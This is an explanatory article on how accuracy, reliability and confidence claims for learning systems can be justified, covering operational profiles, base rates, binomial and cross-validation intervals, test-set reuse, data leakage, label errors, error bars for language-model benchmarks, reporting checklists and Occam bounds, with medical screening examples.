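# How accuracy and confidence claims for learning systems can be justified in high-stakes uses

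## What an accuracy claim has to specify

A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data or searching among candidate programs, rather than from rules a person wrote. Hospitals use learning systems to read scans, carmakers use them to recognise pedestrians, and aircraft developers have proposed them for collision avoidance. Developers often attach a number to such a system, such as 97% accuracy or fewer than one failure in a million uses. Whether the number justifies using the system depends first on what it refers to and then on how someone obtained it. Statisticians, software reliability engineers and safety regulators have all worked on this problem, using terms that overlap and sometimes conflict.

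Accuracy is the share of cases in a stated population that a system gets right, so "97% accurate" is incomplete without the population. The figure alone also doesn't specify what counts as one case (a patient, an eye, a photograph), which mistakes count as failures, who decides whether an output was wrong, which version of the software produced the outputs, or how long the figure remains valid.

### How much the missing parts matter

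An accuracy figure can change greatly with the population tested. Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cited independent tests in which the detector was 53% accurate on general-purpose writing, and alleged that the underlying model suited only academic text. Under the FTC's final order, Workado may make claims about the detector's effectiveness only if it has competent and reliable evidence at the time.

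The definition of failure matters as much, because a buyer who knows a program's accuracy under one definition can't guess its accuracy under another. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of DAIRET, a program that looks for diabetic damage in photographs of the retina, with an ophthalmologist's grading of 1,051 patients in Lodi, Italy. The same outputs gave a sensitivity (the share of diseased cases flagged) of 59.5% for retinopathy of any grade (110 of 185 patients) and 100% for disease serious enough to refer to a specialist (25 of 25). *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern for a different product in Punjab, with sensitivities of 99.6% for any retinopathy, 78.9%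 for referable disease and 26.5% for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

The Lodi team counted patients and classified each by the worse eye, while the Punjab team counted eyes. The studies also used different oracles, the engineering term for procedures that decide whether an output was right. In Lodi the oracle was one experienced ophthalmologist; at the Punjab health centre two graders worked independently and a senior specialist resolved their disagreements. Fifteen patients whom DAIRET had cleared lacked a complete ophthalmologist's report, and a single referable case among them would have cut the sensitivity from 100% to 96.2%.

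An accuracy claim has to specify the software version, because a product can change while keeping the same name. Duggal and colleagues first measured the Punjab product at 68.4% sensitivity and 96.0% specificity, which is the share of healthy cases that a test clears. The developer then reworked the software over four months. At the health centre, its sensitivity was 99.6% and its specificity 64.7%. The site and the patients had also changed, so nobody can tell from these data how much of the difference came from the update.

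Some advertised figures are hard to interpret. Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI product that summarises patient records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The phrase does not define what makes a false output severe or what the 100,000 are. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate", and the company denied wrongdoing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The law firm Troutman (2024) writes that the settlement requires the company to disclose the meaning or definition of any accuracy metric it advertises.

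### Accuracy, reliability and safety

Accuracy is the share of a set of past cases that a system got right, while reliability is the probability that it will work without failure over a stated amount of future use under stated conditions. The two figures can be very different for the same system. If a system is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent of one another, the chance that it gets through 20 cases without an error is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. For 100 cases, it is about 5%.

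Safety is about harm. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system can be safe but unreliable if it fails often and a fail-safe design keeps every failure harmless, or reliable but unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) notes that the same statistical reasoning applies to both properties once an assessor counts only safety-relevant failures. A safety claim also needs a hazard analysis to establish which failures are relevant to safety.

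### The operational profile

Reliability engineers call one occasion on which a system must act a demand: one scan to read, one hazard to avoid. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that the system meets in use. With an oracle to mark each response, these give the probability of failure on demand:

p = Σ P(x) · F(x)

The sum runs over all possible demands x. P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. Suppose a system faces three kinds of demand, which make up 70%, 29% and 1% of its use, and fails only on the rarest, so its failure probability is 0.01. In a workplace where that kind of demand makes up 30% of use, the same system has a failure probability of 0.30.

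For this reason Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a reliability figure belongs to a system together with its users. Two people can run an identical program and face different risks because one enters the inputs that trigger a fault much more often than the other. They may also disagree about what counts as a failure. Counting faults does not remove this dependence on users, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

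The formula treats F(x) as a yes or no. For many learning systems it is a probability, because the same demand can arrive in many forms. Zhao cites experiments in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted the accuracy of the language model LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. So an assessor needs to know how often users write in each format, as well as how often they submit each kind of task.

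For a system that sorts inputs into classes, the counterpart of failure on demand is the probability of misclassifying a random input from the operational profile. The error rate on a test set estimates it, but only if the test set is statistically representative of that profile, an assumption that *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) spells out. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues showed what happens when the mix shifts. They gave language models two reading tests, one with yes/no questions and one with harder multiple-choice questions at high-school level. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got 90.9% right on the yes/no test and 55.2% on the harder one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 90% and 84%. Weighting those scores by three assumed mixes of use gives these overall accuracies:

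| Share of harder questions in use | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 51.7% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

Each model is the same in every row. The spread is wider when a model's performance is more uneven, so a buyer who cannot predict the mix takes less risk with Sonnet 4.5 here. The same effect can occur in medical software. DAIRET's specificity for referable disease was 78% in patients with type 2 diabetes and 50% in those with type 1, although only 77 patients had type 1 and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

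### Base rates

A special case of the mix is the share of people who have the disease at all, its prevalence. Imagine a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 10,000 people of whom 1% are ill. The test flags 95 of the 100 ill people. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 healthy ones, which is 495. Of 590 people with a positive result, 95 are ill, so the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, is about 16%. In general, with prevalence π,

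positive predictive value = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

At a prevalence of 20% the same test would have a positive predictive value of about 83%. Its accuracy is 95% in both settings.

In the Lodi data, for example, 2.4% of patients had referable disease. DAIRET flagged 271 people, of whom 25 had it, giving a positive predictive value of 9.2%. That may be acceptable for initial screening, where a false alarm leads to a specialist's appointment and a missed case may lead to loss of sight. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this trade-off. DAIRET's accuracy for referable disease was 76.6%, whereas a program that cleared every patient without looking at the photographs would have missed all 25 cases and still scored 97.6% on the same people.

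### Three meanings of "confidence"

People use the word "confidence" for three largely unrelated quantities, and the Lodi study can illustrate all of them.

Vassallo and colleagues give the 100% sensitivity for referable disease a 95% confidence interval of 86.3% to 100%. The 95% confidence level means that if researchers repeated the study many times under valid conditions, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true sensitivity. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses that this percentage describes the intervals over the long run, not any single one. The Lodi result therefore does not mean that there is a 95% probability that DAIRET's true sensitivity lies between 86.3% and 100%. This misreading is common even among people with training. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson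 and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians, and found misunderstandings in every group.

A confidence score is a number that a system attaches to one of its predictions. DAIRET shows its users only "suspected" or "not suspected", without a score. Suppose a later version returned 0.8 for one patient's photographs. A doctor could read that as an 80% chance of disease only if the scores were calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the patients who receive 0.8 have the disease. A narrow confidence interval around the program's sensitivity would not show that the scores are calibrated.

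Assurance confidence is an assessor's degree of belief that a safety claim is true, given all the evidence. Suppose a hospital elsewhere wants to know whether DAIRET 2.0 would catch at least 85% of referable cases among its own patients. The interval from Lodi is encouraging, but the assessor must also weigh the single grader, the 15 unverified patients, the absence of severe disease from the sample, and the manufacturer's silence about much of the training data. The assessor might end up 70% sure. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) defines this confidence as a subjective probability, and doubt as 1 minus that probability.

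This belief is separate from the failure probability it concerns, and a decision needs both. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, asked 12 experts to judge the failure probability of a safety function. Three doubted the system and gave very high failure rates. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail on fewer than one demand in 100. But averaging over the full spread of these nine experts' beliefs gave a failure probability of about one in 100, because the remaining 10% of belief covered much worse values.

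People disagree about whether anyone can put a trustworthy number on such a belief. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports significant doubt among practitioners that an absolute probability is attainable, and uses a quantitative method mainly to make comparisons.

### The families of methods

Developers build learning systems in several ways, and the evidence on their reliability differs. Classical statistical models have few parameters and a form that the analyst chooses in advance. Logistic regression, for example, adds up weighted inputs such as age and blood pressure and turns the sum into a probability. Machine learning by optimisation, which includes neural networks, adjusts up to billions of parameters in small steps that reduce the error on training examples. Evolutionary methods vary a population of candidate formulas or programs and keep those that score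 best, which can produce a formula short enough for a person to read. Automatic programming generates a program from examples, tests or a specification. It can use evolution, another kind of search or a language model, so it overlaps with the other families. An accuracy claim about any of these systems needs the same parts, though the oracle may be a formal specification for a sorting program and a panel of doctors for a system that reads medical scans.

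### A claim with its parts in place

Zhao gives an example of a claim about a customer-support assistant that runs on a language model. The assistant reads a customer's account summary and the company's policy documents, answers billing questions and can recommend handing the matter to a person. The company will accept the assistant only if the claim holds.

| Part of the claim | Zhao's specification |
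|---|---|
| Population | Customers of the billing service, with an estimate of how often each kind of request occurs |
| Demand | One billing-dispute conversation, up to an answer, a handover, abandonment or a set limit |
| Failure | Severity 3 or higher: materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account data, or a false report that the dispute is resolved |
| Oracle | Rules or a model as judge, with a sample of cases that experts audit |
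| Version | The model together with its prompts, document retrieval, filters and other settings |
| Requirement | A one-sided 95% upper confidence bound below 2.5% on the probability of failure per conversation |
| Validity | A review date, and a list of changes that require a new assessment |

The upper bound comes from a procedure that, over repeated studies, would give a bound at or above the true failure probability at least 95% of the time. In Zhao's illustration, with hypothetical numbers, testing gives an estimated failure probability of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. Although the estimate meets the 2.5% requirement, the upper bound exceeds it, so the company should not accept the assistant on this evidence. The true probability may still be below 2.5%. A larger sample with the same failure rate would give a lower bound, perhaps low enough for acceptance, provided that the sampled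 conversations resemble those of real customers and the judge marks them correctly.

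## Estimating accuracy from held-out tests

The upper bound in Zhao's customer-support example comes from counting failures in a sample of conversations. Most accuracy figures for learning systems start from a count like this, which a simple calculation turns into an interval. The interval's validity depends on where the cases came from, and first of all on whether they had already been used to develop the system.

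### Why training accuracy misleads

Developers fit a learning system to examples whose answers they know. Scoring it on the same examples measures how closely it fits them, and a system can fit them perfectly by memorising. For example, a program that stores 1,000 scans with their diagnoses and answers "healthy" to any other scan would have a training accuracy of 100% but miss every new patient who is ill. Few real systems are this extreme, but any flexible method picks up chance patterns in its training cases, which raise its training accuracy without helping it on new cases.

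The usual fix is to set some cases aside before fitting starts and score the finished system on them once. Because nothing about the system depends on these held-out cases, the score is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy in the population they came from, meaning that the average score over many possible test sets would equal the true accuracy. The remaining error comes from chance in which cases were drawn, since another 1,000 cases would have given a slightly different score.

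### From a count to an interval

Suppose a system gets 940 of 1,000 held-out cases right. If the cases are independent draws from the population, and the system has the same unknown probability p of being right on each draw, the number right, K, follows the binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here n is the number of cases and C(n, k) counts the ways to choose which k of them are the right ones. The share K/n has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). For large n its distribution is close to a normal curve, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Putting the observed share p̂ in place of p gives the textbook interval:

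p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 940 of 1,000 this runs from 92.5% to 95.5%.

Clopper and Pearson published an exact version in 1934 that does without the normal curve. It keeps every value of p under which the observed count would not be surprising. The lower end, p_L, is the accuracy at which a system would get 940 or more right only 2.5% of the time. The upper end, p_U, is the accuracy at which it would get 940 or fewer right only 2.5% of the time:

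P(K ≥ 940 | p_L) = 0.025 and P(K ≤ 940 | p_U) = 0.025

Solving these numerically gives an interval of 92.3% to 95.4%. The interval misses the true p only when the count falls in one of two tails whose combined probability is at most 5%. This holds for every p and every sample size, so the method always has at least a 95% chance of producing an interval that contains p.

Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 people were ill and the system detected 47 of them. Its sensitivity is also 94%, but the exact interval runs from 83.5% to 98.7%, five times as wide. The system might be missing anywhere from one in 80 ill people to one in six. The 950 healthy people don't count toward this estimate. The textbook formula gives an impossible upper limit of 100.6% here.

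The required sample size therefore depends on how rare the disease is. To estimate sensitivity as precisely as overall accuracy, the developer needs 1,000 ill people, which means testing 20,000 people at 5% prevalence. In the Lodi study, 25 of 1,051 patients had referable disease, and at that rate a study would need about 42,000 patients to include 1,000 with the disease. Researchers can test fewer people by deliberately recruiting ill ones, but they must then recompute accuracy and positive predictive value for the prevalence in real use. Tests in which a system never fails need a related calculation, which is covered with the evidence on rare failures.

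A cruder bound needs no binomial distribution at all. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the average of n independent scores, each between 0 and 1, differs from its expected value by ε or more with probability at most

2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting this to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)), or 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 19 points for 50. The bound allows for the most variable scores possible, so the exact interval is better for right-or-wrong answers. Hoeffding's bound is useful when a test awards partial credit, because the binomial formula does not apply, and when a guarantee must cover many systems at once.

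Both calculations require independent test cases, as well as the realistic sample, fixed version and accurate oracle required in Zhao's example. If any of these conditions fails, the formula still gives an interval, usually about as wide as it would be if they all held.

### Cases that come in groups

Test cases often share a source, such as scans of one patient or questions about one passage of text. A system that fails on one case in such a group is likely to fail on the others, so the group provides less information than the same number of unrelated cases.

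In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect of using fewer templates on GSM-Symbolic, a maths test that produces many variants of each school problem from a template. Qiu scored a small language model on repeated draws of 100 problems. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, but with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

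Survey statisticians describe the loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the maths templates. With ten variants each, the design effect is 7.7, so 100 problems are worth about 13 independent ones. Correlations can be far weaker. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, ρ was about 0.04, although even there a test of 40 tasks from a single repository cut the interval's coverage to 83%.

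The standard remedy is to treat each group as the unit. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computed standard errors this way for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and got 3.05 times the ordinary figure. But the method needs many groups. When Qiu resampled whole templates from a test with only ten, the intervals contained the true value 85% of the time. With one repository, coverage was zero, because variation between groups can't be measured from a single group. Using ρ from earlier evaluations restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for accuracy on a single attempt.

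The Punjab study of retinal photographs counted eyes, and a patient's two eyes form such a group. If ρ were 0.5, a thousand eyes from 500 people would give an accuracy estimate about as precise as one from 667 independent eyes.

### Cross-validation

When there are only a hundred cases, the analyst can hardly spare any for testing alone. Cross-validation uses every case for both fitting and testing. In K-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides n cases into K blocks, fits the system on all but one block, tests it on the block left out, and repeats this until each block has been left out once. The estimated error is the average of the n errors.

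The difficulty is in the interval. These errors are not independent, because cases in the same block share a fitted system and the training sets overlap. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, wrote the variance of the estimate as

σ²/n + ((m − 1)/n) · ω + ((n − m)/n) · γ

where m is the block size, σ² is the variance of one case's error, ω is the covariance between errors in the same block and γ is the covariance between errors in different blocks. The ordinary formula keeps only the first term.

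They then proved that no formula applied to the n errors can estimate this variance without bias for every possible population. The argument is short. Any candidate has to be a weighted sum of products of pairs of errors. Let a be the total weight on squared errors, b the weight on pairs within a block, and c the weight on pairs from different blocks. With μ as the mean error, the expected value of the sum is

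a(σ² + μ²) + b(ω + μ²) + c(γ + μ²)

To match the variance, a, b and c must equal 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, which add up to 1. But they must add up to 0 for the μ² terms to cancel, so no choice of a, b and c meets both conditions. Bengio and Grandvalet note that repeating the procedure with new random blocks doesn't help, because the new errors come from the same data. In their experiments, ignoring the covariances could produce a bias about as large as the variance.

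In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) measured how this affects intervals by simulating 90 cases with 1,000 measurements each, only four of which mattered, and fitting a logistic regression that drops weak predictors. Intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. In an easier setting, with 100 cases and 20 measurements, the miss rates were 14% and 18% in two versions of the problem.

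Their fix, nested cross-validation, runs cross-validation within each training portion and compares its estimate with the result on the block left out. The typical difference between the two, minus the part due to the block's small size, indicates how wide the interval should be. In the easier problems, this cut the miss rates to 5% and 8%, with intervals 1.2 to 1.5 times as wide as those from ordinary cross-validation. Holding out a fifth of the cases instead gave intervals more than twice as wide as the ordinary ones.

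Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation tracks the average error of systems fitted to many different training sets better than it tracks the error of the system fitted to the data at hand. This is a second problem for anyone about to deploy a particular system, such as a hospital that needs to know the error of the single program it uses.

In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) derived an exact formula for the variance that separates each case's influence as a test case from its influence as a training case. They found that K-fold designs have the smallest leading term in the variance among the designs they studied, because all cases are tested equally often and used for training equally often, whereas repeated random splits add noise. They also proved that valid intervals exist for large samples, given a variance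 estimate that converges to the true variance. This is compatible with the 2004 theorem, since such an estimate can still be biased at 90 cases. Cross-validation intervals deserve the least trust when samples are small, which is when people most want to use cross-validation.

### The best of many models

Developers usually try many systems and report the best one. If they choose it by its score on the test set, that score is no longer an unbiased estimate of the system's accuracy.

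Suppose 100 models, each with a true accuracy of exactly 80%, are tested on the same 200 cases. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent of one another, the best score will average about 87%. If the best-scoring model gets 174 of 200 right, its exact 95% interval runs from 81.5% to 91.3%, which excludes the true accuracy. The interval around the best score would exclude the true accuracy about 84% of the time, although each of the 100 intervals is valid on its own.

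The winner's advantage is smaller in practice because models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same cases. A larger test set would also shrink it, to about two points with 2,000 cases.

Hoeffding's bound can allow for the selection. Multiplying the failure probability by the number of models gives 2 · 100 · exp(−2 · 200 · ε²), and setting this to 0.05 gives a margin of 14.4 points, compared with 9.6 for a single model. That margin holds whichever model is selected, but it is too wide to be much use. It is better to select the model on one set of cases, usually called the validation set, and test it alone on another. On 200 fresh cases the selected model here would score 80% on average, and the ordinary interval would be valid again.

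### Public test sets after years of reuse

This selection also happens on a large scale with public benchmarks, because research groups tune their systems against the same test cases for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied the effect on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that had guided image recognition for almost a decade. They gathered 10,000 new photographs from the same website, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them.

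Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The model with the best original score went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error could explain only about one point of the drop.

The pattern across models doesn't fit the explanation that tuning to the old test set caused the drop in accuracy. Newer models had been tuned more, so they should have lost the most. Instead, each point of improvement on the old photographs went with about 1.1 points on the new ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate photographs, the accuracies were almost exactly the same as on the old test set.

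*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) traced part of the problem to how old and new photographs were matched. The matching relied on "selection frequency", the share of human annotators who agreed that a photograph showed the labelled object. This share is a noisy measurement. A photograph can qualify because its annotators happened to be generous, so two sets of photographs can have the same measured share but different true shares.

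The ImageNet result is reassuring about comparisons between models, partly because the old test set is large. With 50,000 photographs, chance shifts a score by only about 0.2 points, so selecting the best-scoring models can inflate their scores only slightly. A hospital's test set of 200 cases is too small to limit the effect of chance in this way. The result is less reassuring about accuracy as an absolute number, since accuracy changed by more than ten points when researchers carefully tried to sample the same population again.

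### Leakage

Leakage is the use of information during development that the system would not have for a new case. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) found surveys reporting it in 329 papers across 17 fields. A later version of their list, published by Princeton University under the same title, had reached 648 papers across 30 fields by May 2024. Some of the errors are elementary, such as having no separate test set. Others are easy to overlook, such as filling in missing values with averages that include the test cases, or giving the model an input that stands in for the answer.

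Racz and Csukly studied attempts to detect schizophrenia from EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Researchers often cut each recording into segments of a few seconds to get more training examples. If they then split the segments at random into training and test sets, segments from the same person end up in both, and the model can learn to identify the person instead of the illness.

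*Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (Racz and Csukly, 2026) reviewed 95 articles and found leakage in 74 of 119 evaluations. The median best accuracy was 97% with leakage and 86% without. Those studies also differed in other ways, so the paper's own experiments, which changed only the split, are stronger evidence. On a public dataset of 14 patients and 14 healthy people, one method scored 97.5% with the data split by segment and 64.7% with it split by person. A recent model pretrained on large amounts of EEG data was just as vulnerable, losing an average of 23 points across three datasets. In a separate experiment, choosing the most informative measurements before splitting the data, another common mistake, added about nine points.

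Results are similar for Parkinson's disease. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) compared the two ways of splitting voice recordings used to detect it. The AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random patient above a random healthy person, was 0.69 to 0.78 when the data were split by person, and 0.11 to 0.20 higher when they were split by recording. Voice recordings therefore do help detect the disease, but less than splitting by recording suggests. On the related task of predicting how severe a patient's disease was, the model tested with a split by person did no better for new patients than guessing the average.

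Practice may be improving, although the evidence is thin. Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, reviewed 44 studies and report that the share with a high risk of leakage fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 (two of only three studies) to 9.5% in 2022–2023. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 93.4% of 91 brain-imaging studies as low risk, but based its ratings on each study's description of its own methods. Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed papers claiming that complex models predict civil wars better than logistic regression, and the advantage disappeared once they removed the leakage. They could not have found any of those errors by reading the papers alone, which is a reason to doubt that ratings based on self-described methods are enough.

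### Wrong labels

An accuracy figure measures agreement with the test set's labels, which are sometimes wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and people then checked them.

For a system that gives yes-or-no answers, suppose the label errors are unrelated to the system's own. With true accuracy a and a share e of wrong labels, the measured accuracy is

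a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a label error rate of e = 3.3%, a perfect system would score 96.7% and a system with a true accuracy of 97% would score 93.9%. Label errors can also inflate the score. If the system learned from the same graders who labelled the test set, it may have learned their mistakes, which the test will then count as correct.

Label errors distort accuracy estimates most for rare classes. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 people are ill. Suppose the system's true sensitivity and specificity are both 94%, and 3.3% of the labels in each group are wrong. About 31 healthy people then carry the label "ill", alongside 48 who really are. The system flags 45 of the 48 and two of the 31, so its measured sensitivity is 47 out of roughly 80, or 59%. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval around 59% without bringing the estimate closer to 94%.

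Label errors seem to affect the ranking of models less than their measured accuracy. The 2021 study found the same order of models after correcting the labels. But a claim that a system is accurate enough for patients depends on its level of accuracy, and checking the labels of the rare class by hand may be more useful than collecting more cases.

### Error bars for language models

Tests of language models have all these problems, and for years most published scores came without an interval. Miller wrote in November 2024 that error bars were "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer tests. The technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models did give intervals, but those for reading tests were probably too narrow because their calculation did not account for the grouping of questions by passage. A few months after Miller, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) wrote in *Position* that benchmark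 users still rarely quantified statistical uncertainty. The statements by Miller and by Bowyer and colleagues are expert judgements, not counts of published papers.

When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends subtracting their scores question by question and computing the standard error of the differences. Questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, and the subtraction removes that shared variation. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them this way halves the variance of the difference.

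Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a comparison needs. In the simplest case, with no randomness in the answers themselves,

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² · ω² / δ²

where δ is the difference worth detecting and ω² is the variance of the per-question differences between the models. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With ω² = 1/9 and δ = 3 points, n is about 969. Many tests are far smaller. Asking each question several times helps when a model's answers vary: in Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

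Miller recommends the textbook interval for a single model's score, but Bowyer and colleagues object that specialised tests often have too few questions for it. In their simulations, where a model's true accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%, textbook 95% intervals from 100-question tests contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. On a test of only 20 questions, a model that answers all of them correctly gets an interval of zero width, which amounts to claiming certainty that its true accuracy is 100%.

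Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead, or a Bayesian one that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. The Wilson interval still uses the normal curve but computes the standard error from each candidate value of p, not from the observed share. For 47 of 50 it gives 83.8% to 97.9%, a little narrower than the exact interval. They consider the exact interval wider than necessary, but that is tolerable in a safety case because the exact interval guarantees its confidence level, while the Wilson interval achieves it only approximately. The choice matters little above a few hundred independent questions, because all the methods then give nearly the same result. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small tests with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups had the right coverage.

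### What a report should contain

Readers can check for most of these errors only if the report includes the relevant facts. In medicine, the main list of facts to report is TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist for studies of clinical prediction models that use regression or machine learning. Gary Collins and colleagues published it in the *BMJ* in 2024. The table applies some of its requirements to the invented system with 940 correct answers.

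| TRIPOD+AI asks for | An adequate entry | What the reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data, dates and eligibility | Every adult screened at two named clinics from January to June, one scan each | Whether the population fits the claim, and whether cases are grouped |
| How assessors determined the outcome | Two specialists graded each scan without seeing the program's output; a third settled disagreements | The quality of the labels |
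| Reasons for the sample size | 1,000 people, expected to include 50 who are ill | Whether there are enough cases of the rare class |
| How the study used the data | The team divided the data by patient before choosing any inputs | Leakage |
| All steps in building the model | The team compared 12 versions on a validation set and ran only the winner on the test set | Selection of the best score |
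| Performance with confidence intervals, including key subgroups | Accuracy 94.0% (92.3% to 95.4%); sensitivity 94.0% (83.5% to 98.7%) | Precision, separately for the ill |
| Availability of data and code | Code public; data available to researchers on request | Whether the other entries are true |

The last row may matter most, given what Kapoor and Narayanan found in the civil-war papers. A team can complete the checklist in good faith and still have a leak that is visible only in the code.

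Language-model tests have no equally established list. Miller asks for the number of questions, the number of groups and the standard error beside every score, plus paired differences whenever a report compares models. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reprints an author checklist under which error bars should also be labelled with the source of variation they capture. Variation from sampling test questions is different from variation between training runs, which can be large for methods that search for programs at random. According to the same checklist, authors should avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, as the textbook interval for 47 of 50 does.

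## Mathematical bounds and certificates

Cases held out for testing can't be used to fit the system. Some results in learning theory avoid the need for a held-out test by bounding a system's true error using only its training errors and the length of its description. Other methods prove how a particular network responds to a whole range of inputs.

### The Occam bound

The program imagined earlier, which stored 1,000 scans with their diagnoses, made no training errors but was useless for new patients. It was also long, because it contained every scan. A short rule that fits the same cases is better evidence of accuracy on new patients, because there are few short rules and so few chances for one to fit by luck. The Occam bound, named after Occam's razor, quantifies how this evidence depends on the rule's length.

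Call any fully specified formula, program or network a hypothesis. Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a code that gives each hypothesis a string of bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m independent training cases, every hypothesis satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

where L is the length of its string.

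The proof starts from the one-sided form of Hoeffding's bound, by which the true error of a hypothesis chosen without looking at the cases exceeds its observed error by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2mε²). Each hypothesis is assigned a share of the permitted failure probability, δ · 2⁻ᴸ. Setting exp(−2mε²) equal to that share and taking logarithms gives 2mε² = L ln 2 + ln(1/δ), and solving for ε gives the margin in the bound. The probability that at least one hypothesis exceeds its margin is at most the sum of the shares. Because no string is the beginning of another, the terms 2⁻ᴸ add up to at most 1, so the shares add up to at most δ.

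For a hypothesis of 200 bits, 10,000 training cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is

√((138.6 + 3.0) / 20,000) = 0.084

or 8.4 percentage points. A held-out set of 10,000 cases gives a margin of 1.2 points by the same inequality, because the term for description length disappears. The Occam bound would need about 473,000 training cases to match it.

*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) proves a tighter version that uses exact binomial probabilities, and shows that nobody can improve it much without further information about the problem. On several public datasets, Langford compared this Occam bound, computed from all the cases, with a test on a held-out fifth. The bound was sometimes better on the smaller datasets, where losing a fifth of the cases matters most.

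### Why the search method does not matter

The bound depends on the length of the hypothesis but not on how it was found. A logistic regression with ten coefficients of 20 bits each takes 200 bits, as does an evolved formula of 40 symbols from an alphabet of 32, at 5 bits per symbol. If the two make the same number of training errors, they get the same bound, even if the evolutionary search tried millions of formulas and the regression was fitted once. This is because the proof covers every hypothesis in the code, including those the search never reached.

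The code must be fixed before anyone sees the training cases. Otherwise a developer could find a 200-bit formula, invent a code that describes it in one bit, and report a margin of 1.4 points instead of 8.4. Langford states the same condition for a "prior", a probability assigned to each hypothesis in advance, which here is 2⁻ᴸ.

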